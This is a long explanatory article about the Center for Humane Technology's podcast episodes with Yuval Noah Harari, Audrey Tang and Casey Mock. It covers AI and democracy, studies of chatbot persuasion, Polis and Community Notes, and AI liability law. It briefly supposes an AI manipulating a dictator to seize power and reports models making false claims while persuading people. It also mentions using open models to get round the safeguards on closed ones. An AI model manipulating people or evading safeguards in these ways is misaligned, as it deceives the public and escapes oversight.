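# The podcast Your Undivided Attention on AI, democracy and governance

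## The podcast, and Yuval Noah Harari on AI and shared stories

*Your Undivided Attention* is a podcast about how new technologies affect people and societies. The Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a US non-profit founded by Tristan Harris, Aza Raskin and Randy Fernando, produces it and releases an episode about every two weeks. Harris and Raskin host the podcast, and Daniel Barcay was a third host for a time. Harris previously spent three years as a design ethicist at Google, according to the Milken Institute. The directory Play Podcasts dates the first episodes to 2019 and listed 160 episodes by May 2026.

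For the first few years the hosts talked mostly about social media. In June 2020, for example, the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) released an interview about online bullying with Fadi Quran, campaign director of the activist network Avaaz. The hosts turned to AI in 2023 with "The AI Dilemma", a talk in which Harris and Raskin relayed worries they had heard from people inside AI laboratories. They gave the talk to heads of institutions and media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco, then released it as an episode. A few episodes later, CHT reported on its *Your Undivided Attention* page that more than 1.6 million people had watched the talk on YouTube. This is CHT's own figure and covers a single talk, so it is a poor guide to how many people listen to an ordinary episode.

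The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) also campaigns for many of the policies that its guests discuss, and in April 2026 it devoted an episode to its own roadmap for AI. The podcast does interview opponents. CHT's current *Your Undivided Attention* page lists a conversation with Ben Buchanan, a former White House AI director who thinks that open societies such as the US must win the AI race against closed ones such as China. Still, the interviewers usually have a stake in the answer, so factual claims from the podcast need checking against other sources.

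A few terms come up throughout. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, is software that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on existing material. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers set during training) are public, so anyone can download, run and modify it, and its developer has little control over how people use it. A deepfake is a realistic but false image, recording or video of a person, made with AI.

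### Harari's argument

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian and the author of *Sapiens* and of *Nexus*, a history of information networks. On 3 October 2024, he and Raskin spoke to an audience at the Commonwealth Club World Affairs of California, and the Bloomberg reporter Shirin Ghaffary moderated. CHT released the recording four days later as *'A Turning Point in History'* (2024).

Harari had been a guest before, in "Two Million Years in Two Hours", a conversation about technology and democracy across human history. The notes to *'A Turning Point in History'* list a 2023 *New York Times* article that he wrote with the hosts, Harris and Raskin, and an open letter of the same year, which he and Raskin signed, calling for a pause of at least six months in AI development. In the transcript of the stage conversation, Center for Humane Technology's *Yuval Noah Harari*, he calls the letter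 "a PR trick" and says nobody expected the companies to stop.

His argument rests on a claim from *Sapiens* that he largely took for granted that evening: people can cooperate in huge numbers because they believe the same stories. In a passage that The Listener quotes, he writes that strangers did not need to know one another; "they just had to know the same story". Harari calls cooperation on this scale the human superpower in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*. The stories include religions, but also nations, laws and money, which work only as long as enough people believe in them. His example on stage was the nation, where taxpayers give up part of their family's income so that people they will never meet can have schools and hospitals. He considers this a recent and hopeful development, quite unlike loyalty to a tribe. *Nexus* adds, according to the Australian Book Review,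 that spoken stories could unite a tribe, but large states became possible only once information could travel quickly across a wide territory.

Harari calls a program AI only if it can make decisions, come up with new ideas and change through learning. By that test, the recommendation algorithms of the 2010s were already a primitive kind of AI. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter set them to raise engagement. Trial and error on millions of users led the algorithms to promote outrage, the easiest way to do this, to the top of the feed. Harari remarked that news editors were among the first workers to be automated. Generative AI can produce stories as well as rank them. Until now, every song, law, currency and religious belief that people encountered had come from a human mind. He compared the change to a wave of immigrants, from California rather than across the Rio Grande, whose cultural ideas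 are very different from those of humans.

Harari thinks AI endangers democracy because he sees democracy as a conversation. He knows of no large democracies in the ancient world, only ones in city states and smaller groups. Before newspapers, the telegraph and radio, millions of people spread across a country could not hold a political discussion. Technology made large democracies possible, so newer technology can also undo them. He asked the audience to picture people talking in a circle, joined by robots that speak loudly, persuasively and with emotion, until nobody can tell the humans from the robots. If democracy means a conversation among humans, he said, it collapses at that point. The conversation also depends on a minimum of goodwill, because the losers of an election accept the result only while they believe that the winners still care about them.

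Harari had already argued in an essay for *The Economist* that AI could gain power in this way without any force. *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system* contrasts the old fear of machines that kill or enslave people with a newer fear of machines that manipulate language. At the Commonwealth Club he only hinted at this argument. He said that intimacy is stronger than attention in the struggle to change minds, and that AI will become better than people at seeming to care. He also observed that no Roman or Chinese emperor ever fell to a democratic revolution, while many fell to an over-powerful subordinate, so an AI could take over a dictatorship by manipulating one very suspicious man. He acknowledged that a democracy is harder to capture this way because it has checks and balances. That is slightly at odds with the rest of the evening, when democracy was presented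 as the fragile system.

Harari's evidence that technology has already damaged the democratic conversation was thin. He pointed out that people in the US, Israel, France and Brazil have all lost the ability to talk to their opponents, and inferred that the cause must be the technology they share and not anything specific to one country. Similar troubles in different places do suggest a common cause, but these countries have much in common besides technology, and he offered no comparison that would isolate its effect.

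### What he asked of lawmakers

Harari wanted two rules immediately. The first is a ban on "counterfeit humans", modelled on the ancient ban on counterfeit money. AI systems could still talk to people, as doctors for instance, provided that everyone knows they are AI. The rule would also cover bots that make a story look popular, since users should know whether the interest comes from people. (Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has worked on defences against deepfakes, a related problem.) The second rule would make companies liable for what their algorithms do, but not for what their users write. Harari would be very reluctant to censor someone who posts a hateful conspiracy theory. But if the company's algorithm picks that post out of millions and promotes it, he would hold the company liable for that choice.

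Harari thought institutions mattered more than either rule, because nobody can write rules in advance for systems that learn and change. He said most governments cannot tell hype from reality because a few companies in two or so countries have nearly all the knowledge. So he proposed an international body that would find out what is happening and tell everyone before it regulated anything. He compared regulations to teeth and said that "before teeth, we need eyes". The body would also need a great deal of money. Ghaffary mentioned that the US AI Safety Institute had about $10 million, as far as she knew, compared with $6.5 billion for OpenAI. Harari saw a practical advantage in starting with funding, since anybody can verify whether a country has paid its share, whereas a secret weapons laboratory is very hard to detect.

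Raskin added a proposal to ban business models that turn human intimacy into a commodity, and a rule of thumb that spending on safety should be about a quarter of spending on making AI more powerful.

### How persuasive the robots are

Harari's persuasive robots were largely conjecture in October 2024, but they are now the best-measured part of his argument. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The stronger models moved opinion by around ten points, with 11.8 for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3.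 In the *Science* version, Hackenburg and colleagues report that reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the model moved it 2.9 points more. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained after a month.

Scientific American reported these results together with a companion paper in *Nature* on candidates. In that study, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Loyalty to a candidate seems harder to shift than a view on policy, though the two papers differ in too many ways for a strict comparison.

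How the models persuaded people matters more for Harari's argument. Hackenburg, Tappin and their co-authors gave the models eight strategies, including storytelling, and the most effective was an instruction to supply facts and evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a bare request to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. In these chats, then, supplying information worked better than the eloquence and intimacy Harari fears. The same instruction also reduced the share of accurate claims from the March 2025 GPT-4o from 78 to 62 per cent. The falsehoods appear to be a by-product, because telling one model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

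However, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave newer models the same fact-heavy instruction and found no overall gain in persuasiveness. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT considerably less so. Tailoring in the British experiments meant giving the model a participant's initial views and some demographic details. Nobody tested a companion in whom a person had confided for months, the case that worried Harari and Raskin.

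Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with ordinary campaign material. Compared with the control group, support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition was 20 percentage points higher among participants who talked with a chatbot and 13.5 points higher among those who watched a campaign video. The video lasted a minute at most, so the chatbots had more time to persuade people.

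*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made a harder comparison, setting AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. AI still beat them by 4.6 points. It sent replies of 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since been coached disappeared, so its advantage evidently came mostly from writing more, faster. Participants also coped badly with that volume, as inaccurate claims persuaded them about as much as accurate ones and barely affected whether they thought their partner had made things up.

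Most of the effect wears off, however. When Hackenburg, Wagner and their co-authors went back to participants after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore have to reach people often, or shortly before a vote. The participants were also paid and had agreed to sit through a long written argument, which most people will not do outside a survey.

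Persuasion may not be the right thing to measure. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A short conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed the most minds were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. A chatbot could therefore affect an election by getting supporters to act, without changing anyone's mind, and Harari's account of robots winning arguments omits this possibility.

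### Would disclosure help?

Harari's first remedy is to tell people when they are talking to a machine. This looks like a weak defence against persuasion on its own, because in earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite in the debaters paper, labelling a message as AI-generated did not reduce its effect. A warning about the chatbot's motive seems to work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) covers 60 British policy questions on which AI had already proved persuasive, and reports that people changed their views less when they knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), with 3,208 participants in two studies, suggests that a brief general warning also helps.

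Harari's main reason for banning counterfeit humans still holds. He wants citizens to know who is taking part in the discussion, and they can learn that from a label even if it leaves them just as persuadable. But a lawmaker who hopes to make AI less persuasive should probably go further than Harari and require chatbots to disclose what their operators have told them to argue.

### Shared stories

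None of these experiments tests the first step of the argument, the one about stories. Harari's stories are shared beliefs such as money or a nation like France, while the storytelling condition used anecdotes in favour of a policy. People accept money because they expect others to accept it, and an experiment that assigns individuals to chatbots one at a time cannot detect a change in what people expect of each other. The small effects that remain after ten months could vanish in a society where friends and institutions pull people back to the common view. They could also add up if everyone uses the same few models and those models lean the same way. Chen and colleagues leave open whether flooding social media with AI content would have similar effects on a much larger scale.

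*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that politics is a minority of what people use chatbots for, and that when they do raise it, they mostly want something explained, summarised, translated or drafted. This does not much resemble the image of robots pushing into a circle. The data come from public traces of selected conversations and cannot show whether anyone's opinion changed. If the pattern holds, though, the nearer risk may be a slanted chatbot that people trust as a reference work, which a ban on impersonation would not catch.

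Specialists have also disputed the historical basis of Harari's argument. *Sapiens* dates the human ability to share fictions to a "cognitive revolution" around 70,000 BCE, which it attributes to changes in the brain and in language. According to The Listener, experts objected that Harari had no evidence for those changes. The geneticist Adam Rutherford said he knew of no other book on which experts and the public disagreed so much. *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a review of *Nexus* in Reason, makes the broader criticism that Harari compresses complicated events into neat episodes and "passes over inconvenient details".

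The first objection is limited, because Harari could give up the date and the brain changes and still be right that nations and currencies depend on common belief. The second is more serious for the October 2024 conversation, where he based much of his warning on history. Harari told the audience that industrial countries built empires because they thought an industrial society needed one, and that societies may make comparable mistakes as they learn to live with AI. Yet Spain and Portugal had overseas empires some three centuries before the first commercial railway. Industry may have changed the purpose of empires, but it can hardly explain why Europeans wanted them.

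Nobody put these criticisms to Harari at the Commonwealth Club. He did defend his preference for older cases, such as the social media of the 2010s, by saying that even ten years of distance makes events easier to understand, but this does not answer the criticism that he leaves things out. In July 2026 he was still presenting AI as the first human creation that can master language and make its own decisions, and use both to rewrite the operating system of civilisation.

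## Audrey Tang on protecting and improving democracy with technology

Harari feared that AI would ruin the conversation on which democracy depends. On 29 February, seven months before his stage appearance, CHT had released a more hopeful episode, *Future-proofing Democracy In the Age of AI with Audrey Tang* (2024). Tang, a programmer, was then Taiwan's digital minister and had first been a guest in 2020, to talk about digital democracy in Taiwan. The new episode was an edited version of a conversation held soon after the Taiwanese election of 13 January 2024.

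Tang's ministry, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, published a transcript of the full recording, *Interview with Your Undivided Attention podcast*, which includes the planning talk around the interview. Harris told Tang that they were "on the same side of the table", and a producer, Sasha Fegan, asked most of the sceptical questions. Harris compared today's democracies to computers still running Windows 95 after the release of a new hacking tool, and asked Tang how to upgrade them. Tang described defences against deception and ways for citizens to tell the government, more often than once every four years, what they want.

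### Defences against deception

Pre-bunking means warning people about a kind of deception before they meet it. In 2022 Tang made a film of herself being deepfaked and showed how easily anyone could do it on a MacBook. She told people not to trust a video that looks like someone they know, even if it answers back, unless an independent source or a digital signature confirms it. Her team repeated the message throughout 2022 and 2023. According to Tang, the deepfakes that appeared in the 2024 campaign "did not have much effect" because people had built up antibodies in their minds.

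She had no comparison group to support this explanation and no measure of the deepfakes' effects. The deepfakes may have been few or badly made, and Taiwanese voters had long experience of Chinese influence campaigns. Her explanation is still plausible. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which pre-bunking changed how people interpreted what they saw on social media, and in more recent experiments a short warning made chatbots less persuasive. How much pre-bunking helped in a national election is unknown. The attacks have also continued, and China now gives generative AI priority in its propaganda, psychological and legal campaigns against Taiwan, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

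Raskin also warned that people who have learned to distrust videos, but cannot verify them, may end up doubting everything. Tang replied that they should look at the actor and the behaviour behind a message, meaning who sent it and whether thousands of accounts are coordinating to push it. She thinks fakes are now so good that nobody can judge a message by its content alone.

Taiwan put this into practice with a single number for government texts. From the start of 2024, official text messages, from water bills to survey invitations, came from 111. Ordinary Taiwanese numbers have ten digits and foreign ones are longer, and Tang said nobody can forge the short one. If a convincing video of Tang arrives from any other number, people can assume she did not send it. Banks and telecoms companies were moving to short numbers of their own. But these numbers only identify the sender, so they don't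 help with a rumour that a friend passes on.

Taiwan has a volunteer project called Cofacts that fact-checks rumours. Anyone can forward a suspicious message to its bot or add the bot to a group chat, even on an encrypted service where outsiders cannot see the messages. This gives volunteers a live sample of what is spreading. They have also trained a language model on earlier fact checks, and it can respond to a new rumour before any person has looked at it. Raskin asked how a democracy could outspend the billions of dollars that investors were putting into AI. Tang said defenders did not need to match the attackers' computing power, because people's attention is limited and only three or four items a day go viral.

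Harris then pointed out a gap in this defence, which is that an attacker could use AI to make different fakes for ten different political tribes, and none of them would have to go viral. Tang agreed that AI makes it possible to persuade people one by one through direct messages. She proposed more pre-bunking and stronger communities, so that fewer lonely people would fall for a fake friend. This is probably the weakest part of her plan, since the chatbots in the experiments described earlier persuaded people in private conversations.

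Her advice on elections was to use only paper ballots. Taiwanese officials hold each ballot above their heads during the count, and YouTubers from the three main parties film it in practically every polling station. Fake videos alleging fraud appeared right after the election, but anyone could check an accusation against the three rival parties' recordings. The count still took only about four hours. This defence is easier to believe in than the pre-bunking, because suspicious voters can watch their own side's recording without having to trust the government or a fact-checker.

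### The dispute over open-weight models

Fegan said that much of Tang's plan relied on open AI models, while Harris and Raskin had recently devoted an episode to the dangers of these models. Raskin thought open models harm democracies most, because an open society's information system is easier to flood and trust is easier to destroy than to build. Harris added that people can use a small open model to find ways around the safeguards on a large closed one.

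Tang shared their fears about frontier AI but did not think that small models made the danger much worse. At the time, open-source developers were doing well with models of 7 or 13 billion parameters, about the largest a good laptop could run. Adjusting such a model to write emails in one's own style does not make it more capable in general. For more powerful models, she described a safety margin in which developers would stop at around one-sixth of the capability they expect to cause harm and look for dangers before going further.

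She also offered a test for deciding which technologies to release. If somebody found a way to make medical-grade masks from household materials, everyone should have the instructions, because masks protect people and she could think of no military use for them. She put the products of a "P3 lab", a high-containment laboratory for dangerous pathogens, at the other extreme. The more a technology resembles something very lethal from such a lab, she said, the more it needs regulation, drills and audits before release, and perhaps nobody should release it at all.

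Harris liked the test and said that they did not really disagree. But he noted that AI can be used for both attack and defence, and for such a technology the test gives no clear answer. In Tang's own example, if only two or three companies made generative AI, they could watermark or record everything their models produced, and anyone could ask them whether a picture was fake. A small open model can rework the picture until the watermark is gone, though open models also let volunteers build their own defences. Tang concluded that it was almost impossible to ban the existing models, so people had to learn to check the sender. This is sensible advice for living with models that are already public, but it does not help decide whether to release the next one. Her reassurance about small models will also stop being valid if they become capable enough to be dangerous.

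Tang still favoured local models in March 2026, when she spoke to CommonWealth Magazine. By then she was Taiwan's cyber ambassador and developing what she calls "civic AI" with colleagues at Oxford. Her main reason was that local models give people control over the tools they use. If a program that summarises public discussions works badly for people in Tainan, they should be able to correct it themselves instead of waiting for an update from Silicon Valley. This is a good argument for letting communities adapt their tools, but it doesn't address Raskin's worry about people who would adapt them to do harm.

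### Polis and bridging statements

The second half of Tang's plan began with Polis, an online tool for finding out what a large group thinks. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements by others. Polis has no reply button, so someone who dislikes a statement cannot argue beneath it and has to write a better one. Polis then highlights bridging statements, which win agreement across groups that otherwise disagree.

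*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) explains the method. The software records an agreement as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and drops anyone who has voted fewer than seven times. It then uses principal components analysis, a standard statistical technique, to place the participants on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike are close together. Finally, it divides the map into two to five opinion groups, without needing data on which participants are on the left or the right.

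To score a statement, Polis first estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with it:

(1 + number who agreed) ÷ (2 + number who voted)

The extra 1 and 2 make the estimate start at one half, so that a statement does not get an extreme score from its first few votes. Polis then multiplies the estimates for all the groups together. Suppose that 100 people vote on two statements, with 80 people in group one and 20 in group two:

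| | Group one (80 people) | Group two (20 people) | Total who agree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 76 agree: 77/82 = 0.94 | 2 agree: 3/22 = 0.14 | 78 | 0.13 |
| Statement B | 56 agree: 57/82 = 0.70 | 14 agree: 15/22 = 0.68 | 70 | 0.47 |

Statement A would win an ordinary vote by 78 to 70, but Statement B wins easily on Polis because the 20 people in group two affect the score as much as the 80 in group one. This protects minorities, but once the software has identified a small group, that group can keep almost any statement from scoring well. The score also doesn't show how much a statement matters to people, a limitation that Small and his co-authors hoped to fix.

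Taiwan first used Polis on a national issue in 2015, when taxi drivers were protesting against Uber. vTaiwan, a volunteer project that brings citizens, officials and interested parties together to discuss new laws, invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers to take part. It also advertised on Facebook to find a wider mix of people. Close to 2,000 people took part, and 1,238 of them voted often enough to be counted. These voters split into two groups, one supporting Uber and the other opposing it. Yet both groups wanted drivers to have liability insurance, and nearly everyone, including taxi drivers, saw Uber's arrival as a chance to improve the service. Tang said that Uber now operates as a legal taxi fleet in Taiwan, and that many of the older fleets have become more like Uber.

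Small and colleagues acknowledge that some of the agreement came from the wording. Uber's opponents tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. Both groups wanted fair regulation, but they disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough, which was much of what the government had to decide. Polis seems more useful for finding a starting point for negotiations than for settling them.

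### Did Polis become Community Notes?

Tang said that the algorithm behind Polis "would eventually find its way into community notes". Community Notes, first called Birdwatch, lets users of X (formerly Twitter) add context to misleading posts. Other users rate each note, and X shows only notes that people with different views find helpful.

The aim is the same as that of Polis, but the algorithm is not. Wojcik and colleagues, who developed it at Twitter, predict the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* with this formula:

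r = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) · f(n)

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i(u) is how generous the user is, and the last term is high when the user's viewpoint matches the note's. The remaining term, i(n), is the note's appeal beyond what the other terms explain, and the algorithm uses it to find notes that appeal broadly. The algorithm places viewpoints on a continuous scale, whereas Polis sorts people into separate groups. The Twitter researchers mention Polis as an earlier tool of the same general kind.

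*The Making of Community Notes*, by Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, does not mention Polis in its history of the project. The pilot began in January 2021 with a rule that 84 per cent of ratings had to be "helpful". The team then tried several algorithms, including variants of the one Google uses to rank web pages, and chose the bridging algorithm because it did best in their tests. *"Coherent Mode" for the World's Public Square* (Megill, Barry and Small, 2022), co-written by Polis co-inventor Colin Megill, also treats the Polis and Community Notes algorithms as different. But a WIRED article quoted in P2P Foundation's *Crowdsourced Factchecking* reports that Jay Baxter, one of the Community Notes engineers, went to Seattle to meet Megill and has called Polis a "major inspiration". Tang was therefore right that Polis influenced Community Notes, but wrong about the algorithm. Harris went further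 and told listeners that Megill had built Community Notes, which appears to be a mistake.

The idea has spread beyond Taiwan. Meta began accepting notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in March 2025, as Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark* reported. Baxter and colleagues cite research in which notes reduced resharing of a post by 50 to 61 per cent. But X shows no note on a false post if people who usually disagree cannot agree on one.

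### Did the public write a better constitution for AI?

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, trains its models with a "constitution", a list of principles for choosing between possible answers. Tang also said that the constitution written by the company's top researchers "pales in comparison" with one that members of the public wrote using Polis.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. The researchers asked 1,002 US adults how a chatbot should behave and received 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. They removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275, and took those with the highest Polis scores until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

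The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. The two models scored nearly the same on general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 per cent) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 per cent), and people who tried both found no significant difference in helpfulness. A small difference in harmlessness, only just statistically significant, seems to favour the company's version. Tang also said in the interview that the public's version was as powerful and less discriminatory, which is a fair summary if one trusts the bias test, but "pales in comparison" is an exaggeration. About half of the concepts appeared in both constitutions, and both models were built for research, not for Anthropic's customers.

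*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes a different objection, that the process is a kind of majority rule, but it seems to overlook how Polis scores work. The participants fell into two opinion groups, and each statement's score was its estimated level of support in one group multiplied by that in the other. The lowest score that earned a place was 0.723, so a statement needed the estimated support of at least 72 per cent of each group. A bigger problem is that Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether a model obeyed its constitution, which *C3AI* (2025) still described as an open question. They also left the model to decide what to do when two principles conflict, though this is where people might disagree most.

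### Who takes part, and does the government listen?

A tool such as Polis matters only if somebody acts on the results. Taiwan's official participation website, Join, gives citizens more leverage than vTaiwan does, because the minister responsible has to answer any petition that 5,000 people sign. When a petition concerns several ministries, civil servants called participation officers arrange meetings with the people affected. Tang counted more than 100 successful meetings. California has since built a similar site, Engaged California, with her advice. In the CommonWealth interview, she said the state had planned to ask teenagers and parents about screens and AI companions, but consulted survivors of the Los Angeles wildfires instead.

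Harris asked Tang about a criticism by Jason Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator. Hsu said that vTaiwan had not been used for a major decision since 2018, because the government does not have to adopt its recommendations, so legislators do not take it seriously. Tang answered that Join had taken over much of the work, and that civil servants gave Join more weight because at least 5,000 citizens backed each petition, whereas vTaiwan's participants were self-selected. The pandemic had also interrupted vTaiwan's weekly meetings and drawn its volunteers into other projects. vTaiwan was now back, with a grant from OpenAI, as something more like a laboratory.

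Tang's reply largely concedes the point about vTaiwan. The community's own list of topics, in *Exploring Generative AI in vTaiwan* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2023), has many entries for 2016 and 2017 but only a few after 2018, such as electric scooters and an open parliament. vTaiwan did revive, and MySociety's *Learnings from Recursive Public* (2024) describes a project with the think tank Chatham House that asked what should come first on the agenda as humanity develops AI, a much broader question than how to regulate Uber. Tang had earlier said, in an interview published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, that vTaiwan "alone passed half a dozen laws", although only the legislature can pass a law.

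Fegan asked whether these methods mostly attract people who are comfortable online. Tang replied that broadband in Taiwan costs about $15 a month even in remote places, and that the government texts survey invitations to random phone numbers. Volunteers then meet in groups of ten, chosen so that each includes different views and some people who can bridge them. Children may receive the texts too, which Tang defended by saying that they will live longer into the future. Random invitations remove one source of bias, but people with time and an interest in politics are still more likely to accept.

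Two months after the recording, Taiwan used this method on fake advertisements, such as videos in which Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, appeared to give investment advice. Tang told CommonWealth that the government sent 200,000 texts asking what people should do together to keep online information trustworthy. Thousands replied, and 447 people, selected to represent the population, met in 44 online rooms. AI kept time, summarised the discussion and encouraged quiet participants to speak. An idea moved forward only if it persuaded the others in the room. The participants proposed labelling unsigned advertisements as probable scams and making platforms share liability for the losses. If a platform refused to cooperate, they wanted to slow its connection by 1 per cent a day.

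The legislature passed a law on digital signatures in May 2024 and one against fraud in July. Tang said that scam advertisements impersonating people fell by more than 94 per cent within 12 months after the fraud law took effect, but she did not say how this was measured or what else had changed in that time. Even if the law caused the whole decline, that would not show that the discussion in the 44 rooms was necessary. In the January recording, two months before those citizens met, Tang had said that Taiwan already held platforms liable for scam advertisements, so that Facebook had to cover a victim's losses if it knew about an advertisement and left it up for more than 24 hours.

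## Making AI developers liable for harm

Taiwan's rule on scam advertisements and Harari's proposal on algorithms mainly concern the liability of platforms. The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) wants the companies that build AI models to pay for the harm their products do. *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* sets out CHT's proposal for a US federal law. Casey Mock, then CHT's policy director, discussed the proposal in CHT's *AI Is Moving Fast. We Need Laws that Will Too*, released on 13 September 2024.

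### How product liability works

Product liability law requires a maker or seller to pay for harm caused by a defective product. In the US it is mostly state law, and judges developed much of it case by case. Suppose a chatbot that answers questions about medicines tells a patient to take a dangerous dose. To win, the patient would first have to show that the chatbot was defective. For instance, its design might be defective because a cheap check against a drug database would have stopped the answer, or the developer might have failed to warn users about mistakes it had seen in its own tests. The patient must then prove causation, meaning that the defect led to the overdose and the overdose led to the injury. Finally, the patient must show damages, which are losses a court can measure in money, such as hospital bills or lost wages.

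Under rules set in advance, a regulator might require a test before release and punish a developer for skipping it, even if nobody gets hurt. Liability instead lets the developer choose its own precautions and makes it pay if they fail. Lawmakers then don't need to know which precautions work, which is useful when the companies understand their models better than any government does. A writer for the Institute for Law & AI adds that liability can work even when people disagree about how big the risks are, because a developer that is right about its model being safe will have little to pay.

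Liability encourages safety only if the developer expects to pay for harm. In an invented case, a $2 million safety test would cut the chance of a $500 million harm by one percentage point. The expected saving is 0.01 × $500 million, or $5 million, so the test is worth its price to society. But if the developer has only a 20 per cent chance of being made to pay, its own expected saving is $1 million, and it has no financial reason to buy the test. That chance must be above 40 per cent before the test makes business sense. Competition weakens the incentive further, because a company that stops to run tests may lose ground to its rivals. A writer for Lawfare describes how this can make spending on safety a strategic disadvantage.

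### What CHT's framework would change

CHT's first aim is to settle whether AI is a product, since US law was unclear on this. It cites *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which, according to CHT, the user of an AI tool had to pay damages and the developer did not. The case is a poor example because the judge fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and nobody had sued OpenAI.

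CHT's framework covers "inherently dangerous" AI, which includes the most capable general-purpose models and any system in a high-risk use. High-risk uses include decisions about jobs, housing and credit, the operation of critical infrastructure, medical devices, and attempts to influence voters. The framework would therefore cover the political chatbots that worried Harari. CHT took its definition of the most capable models from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so a new bill would need its own definition.

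A design would be unreasonably unsafe if, at the time of release, the likelihood and seriousness of the harm outweighed the cost of a safer design and any loss of usefulness. Developers would also have to consider foreseeable misuse, and issue updates, recalls or warnings when they should have learned of a danger after release. This is more lenient than "product liability" may suggest, because a developer that took reasonable care would usually not have to pay. It is fairly close to negligence, which Choi prefers in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) because it focuses on the conduct of the people who build and test a system. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has a much stricter model bill for US states. It would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm from their models whether or not they were at fault.

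CHT also wants rules that apply before any harm occurs. Developers would have to document their tests, reduce the risks they find and publish an "AI Data Sheet" on a model's intended uses, training data, known dangers and safety tests. The Commerce Department could sue to enforce these rules. In return, a court would presume that a developer that followed them had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing proved otherwise.

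This presumption gives developers a reason to do the required tests, but it weakens their reason to do anything more. If the presumption cut the developer's chance of paying in the invented case from 60 to 30 per cent, it would also cut the value of the $2 million test to the developer from $3 million to $1.5 million. The developer would then lose money on the test unless the official rules already required it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a similar bargain. Private bodies overseen by government would certify developers that opt in, and certification would protect them from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models.

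### Air Canada, fake Musks and SB 1047

The notes to Mock's episode list three real cases. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly replied that passengers could claim the discount after booking, and the airline then refused to pay it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected what it understood to be Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

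The ruling supports CHT's view that a company cannot disclaim responsibility for its chatbot. It gives less support to the argument that the law needs changing, since the tribunal relied on the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal also ruled only on Air Canada, which deployed the chatbot, and did not decide what a developer would owe.

Developer liability is harder to apply to scams that use deepfakes of Elon Musk. CHT's framework might let a victim sue the developer of the video software, because this kind of misuse is easy to foresee. But the victim would first have to find out which software the scammers used. It is probably easier to sue the platform that showed the advertisement, as Taiwan allows.

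SB 1047 was a California bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, to be able to shut the model down, and to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage. The state attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, sixteen days after the episode. In his veto message he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. This criticism mostly does not apply to CHT's framework, because the framework covers small models in high-risk uses. On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which makes large frontier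 developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents but gives victims no new right to compensation.

### The case for acting earlier

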